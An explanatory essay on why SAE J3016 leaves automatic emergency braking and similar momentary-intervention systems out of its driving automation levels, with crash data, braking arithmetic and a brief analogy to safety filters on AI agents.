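# Why SAE J3016 leaves automatic emergency braking out of the driving automation levels, and whether AI agent scales should leave out safety filters

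## What J3016 classifies and why brief interventions fall outside it

SAE J3016 is the technical standard behind phrases such as "Level 2 car" and "Level 4 robotaxi". It sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by how a human and a machine divide the work of driving. SAE International, an engineering association, first issued it in January 2014 and has revised it three times. SAE wrote the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021), with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text. Use of the standard is voluntary. SAE calls the levels descriptive rather than normative, because a level describes what the human and the machine are each supposed to do, not whether the system is safe.

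SAE leaves some devices out of Levels 1 to 5 even though they can brake or steer a car without the driver. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent. Electronic stability control helps a driver keep control of a car that is starting to skid, and lane keeping assistance steers a drifting car back into its lane. The reason for excluding them has more to do with the driver than with the device.

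### The driving task and the six levels

What the levels divide up is the dynamic driving task (DDT), meaning all the real-time work of driving in traffic. SAE International lists six parts of it:

- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- watching the road, which includes recognising objects and events and getting ready to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals

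The driving task excludes choosing the destination, the route and the time of departure. SAE takes this boundary from a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon on models of driver behaviour. Michon separated strategic effort (whether and where to travel) from tactical effort (when to overtake, how fast to go) and operational effort (the split-second corrections that hold a lane or avoid a sudden obstacle). The driving task includes the tactical and operational effort.

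J3016 defines driving automation as hardware and software that perform part or all of that task on a sustained basis. The level depends on whether the system handles steering or speed, whether it handles both at once, whether it also does the watching and responding, whether it also handles the fallback, and whether it works only under limited conditions. Fallback means that someone or something keeps driving or brings the car to a safe stop when the system fails or leaves the conditions its makers designed it for.

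| Level | SAE's name | Sustained steering and speed control | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver and system (system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
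| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 1 or 2 system detects some objects and events but misses others, so the driver has to supervise it and perform the rest of the driving task. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 user doesn't have to watch the road but must respond when the system prompts them to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the people on board are passengers.

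J3016 assigns levels to individual features. A car can have several features, so its level at any moment depends on which ones are on. In SAE International's example, one vehicle has Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its owner can also drive it at Level 0 with all of them off.

Levels also depend on design rather than behaviour. The manufacturer assigns the level, because SAE holds that no set of external tests could conclusively establish it. In doing so, the manufacturer declares a division of roles, and a role is the part of the task an actor is expected to perform, whether or not they perform it. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 system is engaged still has the role of the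 user ready to take over. A Level 4 feature under test keeps its level even when a test driver has to supervise it.

SAE identifies three actors in driving: the human user, the driving automation system, and the vehicle's other systems and components. AEB belongs to the third group. SAE acknowledges that the boundary is partly a matter of classification, since a driving automation system may share processors or code with the rest of the car. Even if AEB and a Level 2 feature used the same camera, SAE would treat them as different actors, because only the Level 2 feature takes over part of the driver's work.

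### The exclusion, step by step

In its scope clause SAE International compresses the case against classifying these devices into two sentences. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. AEB, stability control and lane keeping assistance act only for a moment, in a situation that may be hazardous.
2. So they perform no part of the driving task on a sustained basis.
3. So the driver's role is what it was before. The driver still has the entire task.
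4. So these systems are not driving automation, although what they do is automated.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can be automatic without being driving automation. Automation in general is the use of machines to replace human labour, but driving automation requires sustained performance of the driving task. When AEB brakes, the driver is still expected to watch for obstacles and brake for them.

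J3016 leaves AEB out of its levels mainly because they cover only "sustained" automation. Emergency braking is still part of driving. A human who brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian is performing the driving task, and Michon's operational category covers this kind of split-second effort. SAE's position is that AEB performs part of the driving task briefly and then stops.

Clause 3.28 of the 2021 edition defines sustained operation as performing part or all of the driving task "both between and across external events". An external event is anything on the road that calls for a response, such as another vehicle, a lane marking or a sign. The system must therefore respond to events and keep operating when there are none.

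Adaptive cruise control meets both conditions. Tellis, Engelman and colleagues (2016) use it as their model case in *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*: the system slows for a vehicle ahead, keeps adjusting its speed while following, and returns to the chosen speed once that vehicle leaves the lane. AEB also responds to events, but between emergencies it leaves the car's speed entirely to the driver. Ordinary cruise control can hold a speed for hours but doesn't respond to anything outside the car. SAE defines "sustained" by these two conditions and sets no minimum duration.

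A strict reader could object to this argument because AEB performs some or all of the monitoring part of the driving task on a sustained basis. AEB rarely brakes, but it has to watch the road constantly to catch emergencies, and watching the road is part of the driving task. SAE International's own definition of active safety systems, which include AEB, begins with sensing and monitoring conditions inside and outside the vehicle.

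SAE does not address this objection directly, but its text supports a reply. Classification starts with control of the vehicle's motion, so a feature that never steers or regulates speed on a sustained basis is excluded before monitoring is considered. That reply is a little formal, and the driver's role provides a better one. The driver of a car with AEB must still watch for everything, including the hazards AEB is designed to detect, so AEB duplicates some of the driver's work without reducing it. SAE treats warning systems the same way. A blind-spot monitor may scan the next lane for the whole trip, but SAE excludes it from the taxonomy because it neither automates the driving task nor changes what the driver has to do.

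"Role" here means the driver's share of the work, not a job title, since the person behind the wheel is called a driver at Levels 0, 1 and 2 alike. That share changes at Level 1. With adaptive cruise control engaged, the system regulates the gap to the car in front, and the driver does everything else and supervises the system. Tellis and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much of a change this is. They define driving automation by the fact that it alters the driver's role, and they offer adaptive cruise control as an example, but a page later they write that assist functions of this kind "do not substantially alter the role of the driver". The statements are compatible only if a small reallocation of work counts as a change of role. Changes of role are therefore a matter of degree at the bottom of the scale, and the test of sustained operation draws the clear line. AEB falls below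 that line because it does not take over any of the driver's share of the work.

### Off the scale, or at Level 0?

J3016 states the exclusion in two ways. Its scope clause says that active safety systems "are excluded from the scope" of the taxonomy, and clause 8.13 likewise says that features that intervene momentarily are not classifiable. But a note to clause 3.28 says they are not classifiable "other than at Level 0", which implies that they do have a level.

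Other SAE documents use the looser wording. SAE International's glossary *Active Safety Systems Terms and Definitions* (J3063, 2021) describes warning and momentary intervention systems as "SAE Level 0 as defined in SAE J3016". *Driver-Vehicle Interface Considerations for Lane Keeping Assistance Systems* (J3048, 2024), a guide to controls and displays, states that lane keeping assistance systems "are SAE Level 0". The guide's 2016 edition said only that they are not classified as a driving automation system. J3016 did not change on this point between the two editions.

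Much of the conflict goes away if Level 0 describes a way of driving rather than a device. SAE International defines Level 0 as the driver's performance of the entire driving task, "even when enhanced by active safety systems". Driving automation systems are defined as Levels 1 to 5, so Level 0 has no system of its own. A person driving a car with AEB is driving at Level 0, even when the brakes come on by themselves. Both of SAE's phrasings fit this reading, since both mean that AEB does not raise the driving to a higher level.

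The label "Level 0" cannot be defended when it is applied to the device itself. SAE allows active safety systems in vehicles with driving automation at any level. If a separate emergency brake fires while a Level 2 feature is steering and controlling speed on a motorway, the driving at that moment is at Level 2. This is because SAE sets the level of the driving by the engaged feature, and treats levels as mutually exclusive for any one feature. Labelling the brake Level 0 would give the same moment a second level. Read charitably, "is Level 0" means that the brake adds no level of its own.

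Tellis and colleagues show how the shorthand could arise. They classify features with a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the feature performs sustained control of steering or speed, in response to external objects or events, in place of the driver. If it does not, the feature is Level 0, so a windscreen wiper would also be Level 0. They place crash-imminent braking and stability control in Level 0 but state that such systems are not driving automation. They add in a note that another taxonomy, such as one for active safety systems, could still classify them.

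That note matters more than the label, because a reader who treats AEB as outside the scale will look for another scale to describe it, such as the one German researchers later proposed for brief interventions. If readers file AEB under "No Driving Automation" instead, they may assume that there is nothing more to describe and that a car with a powerful emergency brake is not interestingly different from a car without one.

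### Where the rule came from

Before the first edition of J3016 appeared, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had published a set of automation levels in a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. According to SAE International, its task force reviewed that work, discussed it with BASt and largely adopted the levels. SAE added a sixth level for full automation, changed the names accordingly and supplied supporting terms, including the dynamic driving task. It uses these supporting terms to state the exclusion of brief interventions.

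The fullest account of why brief interventions should stay out of the levels comes from March 2016, between the first and second editions of J3016. Six carmakers (Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen's American arm) were working on a project through the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP), with sponsorship from the US road-safety regulator. They considered three sets of levels: the regulator's own from 2013, the BASt levels, and SAE's from 2014. Tellis and colleagues, who wrote up the project, judged SAE's levels the best match for what they wanted. They thought a good scheme should make the roles of driver and system unambiguous, give every system exactly one classification, and let engineers work out the relevant requirements as soon as they propose a design. It should also be simple enough for drivers and not depend on any particular technology.

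Their case for the exclusion begins with the driver, whose job changes as automation spreads. People tend to trust a technology that seems to work, perhaps more than its maker intended, so drivers need to know when their job has changed. On this account, stability control helps briefly in a specified situation and improves the driver's performance without changing the driver's role. Driving automation differs from such systems in "intent, extent and/or duration".

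A second reason for the rule, and a stronger one than the definitions, is that features can combine into a higher level. When a driver engages Level 1 lane centring and Level 1 adaptive cruise control together, the result is Level 2, because the automation now controls both steering and speed. Tellis and colleagues see a particular danger of complacency at Level 2, where the driver has little to do with hands and feet but must pay as much attention to the road as if there were no automation. They want the line between Levels 0 and 1 to separate systems that can combine into Level 2 from systems that cannot. Adaptive cruise control combined with AEB is still Level 1, however good the AEB is, because the driver still has to steer.

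Excluding emergency functions from the count of automated subtasks prevents a maker from reaching a higher level by adding more of them. The exclusion assumes that a safety system that seldom acts will not change how people drive. Tellis and colleagues assign roles based on the system's design and do not test that assumption for emergency braking.

SAE published the second edition of J3016 in September 2016. Its preface credits the CAMP research and a European project called AdaptIVe for lessons behind the revision. The edition describes its changes as clarifying what the taxonomy does and does not apply to and how Levels 0 to 2 differ. It kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of the 2014 levels. SAE thus presented the exclusion as a clarification of the existing scheme, not a new policy. Clause 3.21 of the 2016 edition already defines "sustained" in the words that clause 3.28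 uses today. Six months earlier, Tellis and colleagues had written of operation "between and across" driving events. The 2016 edition also notes that brief interventions are not classifiable "other than at level 0", so J3016 has described them both as outside the taxonomy and as Level 0 since at least 2016.

The next revision, which SAE International published in June 2018, repeats the 2016 passage saying that active safety systems "merely provide momentary intervention". In 2021 SAE dropped "merely" and acknowledged that these systems "perform automated functions". It also explicitly included warning systems in the exclusion and changed "automated emergency braking" to "automatic emergency braking". None of these edits changed what the levels cover. They seem to respond to people who could not see how a car that brakes by itself might count as having no automation.

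The April 2021 edition of J3016 appears to be the latest SAE has published, though a successor is in preparation. One standards catalogue lists the ISO version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE, 2021), as "to be revised" and dates that stage from June 2023 to October 2025. The German standards body lists a project for the ISO/SAE successor draft with a start date in August 2023, and the British standards body lists the 2021 ISO/SAE text as current but under review.

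### From cars to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. A safety filter checks actions proposed by another controller and blocks or alters any that break a safety condition. On an agent that writes software, for example, a filter might block a command that would wipe a customer database and let other commands through. A safety classifier is a filter that uses a trained model to judge whether an input, output or action is allowed. An agent autonomy scale sorts agents into levels by how much they do without human involvement, much as J3016 sorts driving features by how much of the driving they take over.

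By SAE's reasoning about AEB, a safety filter should not change an AI agent's level if it steps in only when an action is dangerous and leaves the rest of the task to whoever was already doing it. But SAE excluded AEB from the levels with a human driver in mind, and an agent's filter usually checks a machine. When a car drives itself, SAE counts emergency braking as part of the automated driving system. Some filters also do more than guard against hazards. A permission classifier determines whether an agent's action can run without a person's approval. If a person used to approve such actions, the classifier has taken over part of that person's job, which looks like a change of role in SAE's terms.

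## Automatic emergency braking and the driver's job

SAE's case for leaving AEB out of the levels depends on the claim that drivers have the same job with or without AEB. Following one emergency stop from start to finish shows what the system does and what remains for the driver. Crash records and studies of behaviour provide evidence on the separate question of whether drivers keep doing their part.

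### One emergency stop

Suppose a car is closing on a stationary one and its driver has not reacted. A typical system goes through six stages:

1. Sensors look for obstacles whenever the car is moving forward. Most designs combine radar with a camera, though some use two cameras.
2. A computer estimates the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it.
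3. When that time gets too short, a light, a sound or a vibration warns the driver.
4. If the driver still does too little, some systems brake lightly. This takes off some speed and also acts as a second warning.
5. If the gap keeps closing, the system brakes hard.
6. The system releases the brakes when the danger has passed, or some time after the car has stopped.

Time to collision assumes that nobody changes speed, so a low value doesn't mean a crash will happen. It drops whenever a driver approaches a queue at traffic lights, and the driver usually then brakes. AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), a report on track tests by the American motoring organisation, describes AEB as braking when a collision threatens and the driver's response is insufficient. AEB is therefore designed for a car whose driver is supposed to respond first.

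Before the event, that driver performs the whole driving task, including keeping a safe distance and braking in good time. When the warning comes, the driver should brake or steer away rather than wait for the system to act. While the system is braking, the driver still has to steer, and can brake harder if the system isn't braking hard enough. Afterwards, the driver decides whether to move off or pull over.

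NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, uses the term AEB for two functions that a car may have separately or together. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes by itself, while dynamic brake support adds force when the driver brakes too gently.

*An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour* (Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster, 2025) uses data from Volvo and Renault trucks registered in France and Germany. These trucks first show a steady red light, then flash a light and sound a warning, then in some cases brake lightly, and finally brake at more than 5 m/s². The data include tens of thousands of events from 2019 to 2021 in which the system braked, and only 4.8% of these reached the last stage. The driver is supposed to brake first, and in about three-quarters of the events the driver was already braking before the audible warning.

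### The arithmetic of braking late

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, towards a stationary car, with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s². That is hard braking on a dry road. With speed v and deceleration a:

- braking distance = v²/2a = 13.9²/16 ≈ 12 m
- braking time = v/a = 13.9/8 ≈ 1.7 s
- time to collision when braking must start = v/2a ≈ 0.9 s

A stop lasting 1.7 seconds can begin 0.9 seconds before impact because the 0.9 seconds is how long the car would take to cover those 12 metres without braking. Braking to a stop halves its average speed over that distance, so it takes about twice as long.

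If the system starts braking at 6 metres instead of 12, the car hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h, with half its original energy, so late braking is still worth having. Stopping in time is much harder at higher speeds. At 100 km/h the car needs 48 metres, four times the distance, and the system has to recognise the obstacle and commit to braking 1.7 seconds before the car would reach it.

Real systems allow some margin, partly because brakes take a moment to build up force. AAA drove three 2024 models toward a foam car at 35 mph (56 km/h), five times each. The test drivers stayed off the brake and lifted off the accelerator when the warning came. To stop from that speed at a steady 8 m/s², a car must start braking about 1 second before it would otherwise hit the target. The table gives averages calculated from the individual runs.

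| 2024 model | Time to collision at warning | Time to collision when braking began | Distance left after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Grand Cherokee | 1.94 s | 1.15 s | 2.1 m |
| Nissan Rogue | 1.85 s | 1.80 s | 1.6 m |
| Subaru Outback | 3.17 s | 1.93 s | 2.1 m |

The Nissan's warning and braking came almost together, so its driver had no real chance to respond to the warning. The Subaru's driver had more than a second. The driver's official job is the same in both cars, but only the Subaru's design leaves time to do it after the warning.

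How hard a car brakes matters as well as how early it starts. A 2017 Grand Cherokee began braking about 17 metres from the target, almost the same point as the 2024 version, and hit it at an average of 24.3 mph (39 km/h). The distances imply that the older car decelerated at roughly 3.5 m/s² and the newer one at a little under 8 m/s².

AEB brakes late because two or three seconds earlier, an attentive driver may be about to change lanes or brake, and an unnecessary emergency stop is a hazard to the car behind. Waiting leaves the decision with the driver for as long as possible. It also means AEB brakes only briefly when it does act.

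### Watching all the time, braking for 1.7 seconds

If the car in the example makes one such stop in an hour's drive, AEB brakes for 1.7 of 3,600 seconds, or about 0.05% of the time. In most hours it doesn't brake at all, though its sensors work the whole time.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road between emergencies, but this doesn't make it sustained in SAE's sense, because monitoring neither controls the car's motion nor lets the driver stop watching. Even if a driver needed ten emergency stops in an hour, AEB would still leave the car's speed to the driver between them.

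AEB still leaves much of the work of watching the road to the driver. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* tested four 2022 models. They avoided hitting a stationary car in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph and in 6 of 20 at 40 mph. When the other car crossed their path at a junction, or came towards them as they turned left, they hit it every time without slowing down. Newer cars do better in the situations AEB was built for. In AAA's later tests, the 2024 models avoided the stationary target in all 45 runs at up to 35 mph. At 55 mph, though, the 2024 Nissan neither warned nor braked in two attempts, and the driver had to swerve.

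### Crashes avoided

AEB prevents many crashes. The best recent figures come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched the build records of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 US states.

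Build records don't include mileage, so the analysts used crashes in which the car was hit from behind to measure how much each group of cars was on the road. AEB shouldn't have much effect on how often a car is hit from behind. If cars with AEB run into others less often, relative to how often others run into them, the system is probably the reason.

The raw counts in a companion study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), show how the calculation works. Cars with AEB struck another vehicle from behind 6,104 times and were struck 25,925 times, a ratio of 0.24. For cars without AEB, the counts were 5,213 and 10,502, a ratio of 0.50. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.47, a crude reduction of 53%. Adjusting for differences such as model year and state lowers the estimate to 48%.

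In the main study, PARTS estimated that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49.1% (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%). The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with a moderate or worse injury and 41.8% for those with a serious or fatal injury. Newer systems reduced crashes more, by 51.6% in model years 2021–2023 compared with 45.5% in 2015–2017. AEB designed to detect pedestrians had a much smaller effect, reducing injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by 8.5%.

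These figures describe cars built with AEB, whether or not it was switched on. All of those cars also had forward collision warning, so drivers prevented an unknown share of the avoided crashes by responding to a warning. The 49% therefore doesn't measure how much of the driver's braking a machine has taken over.

The companion study checked the method with odometer readings from 8.6 million vehicles. PARTS found a reduction of 50% when it measured per mile and 48% when it used the indirect method. The agreement is reassuring, although the mileage data covered only small SUVs and pickup trucks and included no information about the drivers.

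Smaller trials can't settle the question. In *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, 169 drivers covered more than 3 million miles in 150 trucks with emergency braking, and had no rear-end crashes of the kind the systems are meant to prevent. In PARTS's mileage data, vehicles without AEB rear-ended another vehicle only about once every 4.5 million miles. Trucks are different, but 3 million miles without such a crash would not be surprising even without emergency braking.

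*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) uses a different method and reports lower estimates. It combines Texas vehicle registrations from 2010 to 2018 with the state's police accident reports. The study compares versions of the same model that gained driver assistance in different years, assuming that buyers did not choose the more expensive version just to get it. Single-vehicle accidents fell by 14% and multi-vehicle accidents by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third, while the estimate for fatal multi-vehicle accidents was close to zero and very uncertain.

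The 11% and 49% figures conflict less than they seem to. The Texas figures cover accidents of every kind, including many that AEB can't affect, and they count any car on which the equipment was available. They also measure a bundle that includes adaptive cruise control and lane departure warning, so they aren't really an estimate for AEB alone.

### Do drivers change how they drive?

Drivers may change their behaviour after a new system is introduced, in ways its designers did not intend. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation. The usual worry is that people who feel safer take more risks, such as following more closely or looking at their phones.

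Crash statistics can't rule this out, because they measure only the net result. Suppose AEB would prevent 60% of rear-end crashes if everyone drove as before, but drivers respond by getting into 25% more dangerous situations. Crashes then fall to 0.4 × 1.25, or half the old number. A study would find a 50% reduction, just as it would if AEB prevented half of these crashes and drivers didn't change their behavior. Maheshri and colleagues say they count any riskier driving as part of the effect, because they want to know what happens on real roads.

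The evidence that drivers adapt is clearest for anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels locking when the driver brakes hard. Sagberg and colleagues (1996) found that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely than taxis without them. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that riskier driving offset some of the safety benefit of airbags and anti-lock brakes. Two of those three later worked on the Texas study, so they were unlikely to assume that drivers never adapt.

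Evidence on stability control is harder to use. In a 2023 study, Wåhlberg and Dorn examined its effect on fatal crash rates, but according to Maheshri and colleagues, they did not compare cars with and without the system. A study without that comparison can't show whether drivers with stability control take corners faster.

There are null results too. Bao and colleagues (2012) followed 18 professional truck drivers with and without a collision warning system. According to Schindler and colleagues, the drivers came within one second of the vehicle ahead in 15.9% of following episodes with the warnings and 16.3% without them. In dense traffic and bad weather, though, they kept a longer average gap with the warnings. The trial was small, and the system warned drivers but did not brake for them.

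The most suggestive figures on AEB itself come from the European trucks. Schindler and colleagues identified 56 cases in which full emergency braking began before the driver had touched the brake. The gap to the vehicle ahead had averaged 0.92 seconds and was under one second in more than half of the cases. In nine cases, the driver never braked. The researchers say drivers may have come to rely on the system and accepted shorter gaps.

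That is possible, but these data can't show it. The researchers chose cases in which emergency braking had occurred, and close following is one cause of emergency braking. They did not compare these trucks with trucks that lacked the system. They also had no video of the drivers, so a driver who trusted the brakes would look the same in the records as one who was distracted or half asleep.

Passenger cars raise the same difficulty. In *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018) collected a year of data from 1,021 Cadillacs with automatic braking. Schindler and colleagues report that drivers in the study were already slowing down in about a third of the interventions examined and did not brake at all in 48%. Some of the drivers who did not brake may have been relying on the car, while others may have seen that the vehicle ahead was about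 to turn off.

Crash data give indirect evidence against a large change in driver behaviour. If drivers with AEB followed more closely and left the braking to the car, they would stop more abruptly, and other vehicles would presumably hit them from behind more often. PARTS found that vehicles with AEB were struck from behind 6% less often per mile, though a more cautious calculation put the reduction between −3% and 14%, a range that includes no difference. Nobody observed the driving itself, so the result roughly limits how much drivers could have adapted but doesn't rule out adaptation.

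Drivers whose own cars lack AEB may also adapt to it. In *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* (2020), volunteers in a simulator drove a car without driver assistance through intersections. Those who believed that an approaching car had AEB took less care to protect themselves. This result doesn't contradict SAE's claim, which concerns the driver of the equipped car, but a rule based only on that driver's behavior won't account for the effect.

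Large-scale adaptation to AEB looks unlikely, though some adaptation looks plausible. Drivers may adapt more readily to anti-lock brakes because they can feel the difference whenever they brake hard, whereas AEB can go for years without doing anything noticeable. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would take a study that measured following distance and attention in the same drivers before and after they got AEB.

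### What "by design" leaves open

Under SAE J3016, the system's design determines the driver's role. A driver who follows too closely because AEB will probably catch a mistake is still responsible for the whole driving task and is performing it badly.

Levels do not depend on how drivers behave, for a practical reason. A manufacturer has to assign a level before it sells the car, when nobody yet knows how buyers will behave. If levels depended on behaviour, the same car would be at one level with a careful driver and at another with a careless one, and the manufacturer could not state the car's level.

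But if careless driving isn't evidence against the claim that the driver's role is unchanged, careful driving isn't evidence for it either. The claim is then about how the task is assigned, so null results such as Bao's don't support it. J3016 therefore isn't evidence that AEB leaves drivers as attentive as before.

Excluding AEB also fits poorly with one of the reasons for having levels. Tellis and colleagues raised a worry about over-trust, which concerns what drivers actually do. If over-trust matters when a car has adaptive cruise control, it ought to matter when a car has AEB, but the levels have no place to record it.

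This problem has been manageable so far because AEB has had obvious gaps, and relying on it was plainly foolish. That is becoming less true at low speeds. A driver in slow city traffic whose car has always stopped for the vehicle ahead has some reason to expect it to stop next time. J3016 sets no degree of reliability at which that expectation becomes legitimate. The driver's assigned job stays the same, however good AEB gets, until a system takes over some of the driving between emergencies.

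## Cruise control, lane keeping and parking: where the line falls

J3016 counts a feature as driving automation only if it works both during external events and between them, regardless of how long it runs. Conventional cruise control is Level 0 even if it runs for an hour on an empty motorway, while a parking feature that turns the wheel for fifteen seconds is Level 1. These times are only illustrations.

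| Feature | How long it might act | Classification | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cruise control | An hour | Not driving automation | It doesn't respond to external events |
| Adaptive cruise control | 20 seconds or an hour | Level 1 | It controls speed during events and between them |
| Parking feature that only steers | 15 seconds | Level 1 | It does all the steering for the manoeuvre |
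| Lane keeping assistance | A second at a time | Not driving automation | It leaves the steering to the driver between lane departures |
| Lane centring | 20 seconds or an hour | Level 1 | It steers wherever the car is in the lane |

### Holding a speed

Conventional cruise control compares the car's speed with the speed the driver chose and adjusts the engine to match. If a lorry ahead slows down, the car keeps going at the chosen speed until the driver brakes, so SAE International excludes the system from its driving automation levels.

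Conventional cruise control and AEB together do not make a Level 1 feature, even though AEB responds to events, because neither qualifies by itself. In practice, the driver must also still slow down for every lorry and queue, and AEB helps only when the driver has failed to. If a maker designed the braking to start early and gently enough to follow traffic, the combination would be adaptive cruise control.

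Cruise control is harder to reconcile with SAE's argument about the driver's role. It lets the driver take a foot off the accelerator for an hour, which is more relief than AEB ever gives. SAE describes a Level 1 system as one that controls steering or speed and also does the limited detection that goes with it. Cruise control detects nothing on the road, so SAE doesn't count it as taking over part of the driving task. That distinction is defensible, but it depends on SAE's definition, and a driver would probably say that cruise control had taken over some of the work.

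Adaptive cruise control meets both parts of the test. It is Level 1 even if the driver cancels it after 20 seconds or it works only at high speeds. Its detection can still be inadequate, as in one of SAE's examples, where the system fails to keep its distance on a curve and the driver has to brake.

### Parking and other short manoeuvres

SAE International has a category for features that carry out one narrowly defined manoeuvre. In its Level 1 example, the system steers the car into a parallel parking space while the driver works the pedals and supervises. A Level 2 version also controls the speed. SAE's Level 3 example is a feature that overtakes a slower vehicle on a motorway without the driver's supervision.

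Parking and overtaking features don't fit the phrase "between and across external events" well. During a parallel park, the feature has to respond to the kerb and the parked cars almost the whole time, so it is hard to find a stretch "between" events. Overtaking is itself a response to an event, the slow vehicle ahead.

The feature's response to events can also be limited. In another of SAE's examples, a driver stands outside the car and holds down a button on the key fob while a Level 2 feature parks it. If a dog walks into the car's path, the driver lets go of the button and the car stops. The feature is still Level 2 even though the driver responded to the dog. A simple parking system could measure the gap once and then follow a fixed path into it, responding to its surroundings hardly more than cruise control does. SAE doesn't discuss such a design.

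If we apply the definition within the manoeuvre, parking could fit, because the feature does all the steering from start to finish, whether or not the car is close to an obstacle at a given moment. But AEB would then fit too, because it can do all the braking from the start of an emergency stop to the end.

Parking features and AEB are easier to tell apart by how the driver and the system divide the work. A driver who starts a parking feature hands over the steering for a defined job and is then supposed to supervise. Nobody hands the braking over to AEB, and the driver is supposed to be braking already when it acts. Parking features therefore fit SAE's argument about roles easily, but fit its definition of "sustained" only on a loose reading. SAE could fix this by defining "sustained" as doing part of the driving task, including responding to events, for as long as the driver has the feature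 engaged. That definition would include parking features and still exclude AEB and conventional cruise control.

### Twenty-two corrections on a bend

Lane keeping assistance and lane centring may use the same camera and steering motor. J3048, SAE International's guide to controls and displays for lane keeping assistance, describes a system that acts when a car is leaving its lane and the driver has not signalled or started to steer back. Lane centring adjusts the steering on a sustained basis to hold the car's position. Only lane centring meets the part of the definition that requires operation between events, because it still steers when the car is well inside its lane, while lane keeping assistance leaves all the steering there to the driver.

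A system can count as lane centring whether or not the driver's hands must stay on the wheel. The scope of J3048's 2016 edition, as reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, covers systems with or without a minimum steering effort from the driver.

The two kinds of system are hardest to tell apart when lane keeping assistance has to act repeatedly. Take a car travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) round a bend 1 km long with a radius of 500 metres. The bend takes 40 seconds. Suppose the driver stops steering and the wheels straighten:

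- outward acceleration relative to the lane = v²/R = 25²/500 = 1.25 m/s²
- time to drift 0.85 m, from mid-lane to the line = √(2 × 0.85/1.25) ≈ 1.2 s

Now suppose the system steers for one second each time the car reaches the line, sending it back inward at 0.5 m/s, and then lets the wheels straighten. The car returns to the line after 2 × 0.5/1.25 = 0.8 seconds. Each cycle lasts 1.8 seconds, so the system makes about 22 corrections on the bend and steers for more than half of it. A real system might stop correcting sooner, since SAE warns that curvature can affect these systems and that they are not guaranteed to prevent drifting.

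A lane centring system might barely move the wheel for ten seconds on a straight road with no wind, so the amount of steering doesn't distinguish it from lane keeping assistance.

Under J3016, the system on the bend is still lane keeping assistance, because it has responded to 22 departures and left the steering in the 0.8 seconds between them to a driver who should have been steering all along. One could object that keeping a car in its lane consists of small corrections anyway, and SAE itself lists micro-corrections to steering among the operational parts of driving. It isn't obvious why a human who makes 22 of them is performing the driving task but a machine that does the same is not.

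A better test is what each system does when the car is slightly off centre. If a gust moves the car 20 cm sideways, lane centring steers it back, while lane keeping assistance does nothing until the car nears the line. Engineers call the range in which a controller does nothing its dead band, and can measure it on a test track.

But a dead band can be any width. A manufacturer could start with a system that ignores the first 80 cm of drift on either side, then reduce this to 50 cm, 20 cm and 5 cm. The system is clearly lane keeping assistance at 80 cm and effectively lane centring at 5 cm. J3016 gives no width at which one becomes the other, and SAE doesn't allow fractional levels.

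### Why the manufacturer's intent decides

SAE classifies the system by its purpose. The 2024 edition of J3048 states that lane keeping assistance is designed to deal with crashes caused by inadvertent lane or road departures, a statement that is absent from the scope of the 2016 edition. A system with this purpose is lane keeping assistance even if a negligent driver triggers it 22 times in a row.

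Manufacturers assign every J3016 level this way, based on the system's design rather than on tests. In SAE International's flow chart, the level depends on how the driver and the system divide the work, and a recording of the steering doesn't show what the driver was supposed to do. The 40 seconds on the bend could come from a driver who was told to steer and didn't, or from one who was told to supervise a poor lane centring system. SAE bases roles on the design and the instructions to the user, so the owner's manual counts as evidence.

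Classifying by intent also means that a system keeps its level when it works badly. A lane centring system that fails to detect the markings and corrects too late may behave like lane keeping assistance for a while. If classified by behaviour, it would drop out of Level 1. SAE treats it as a Level 1 system with a deficiency, which is more useful to someone who wants to know what the driver should be doing.

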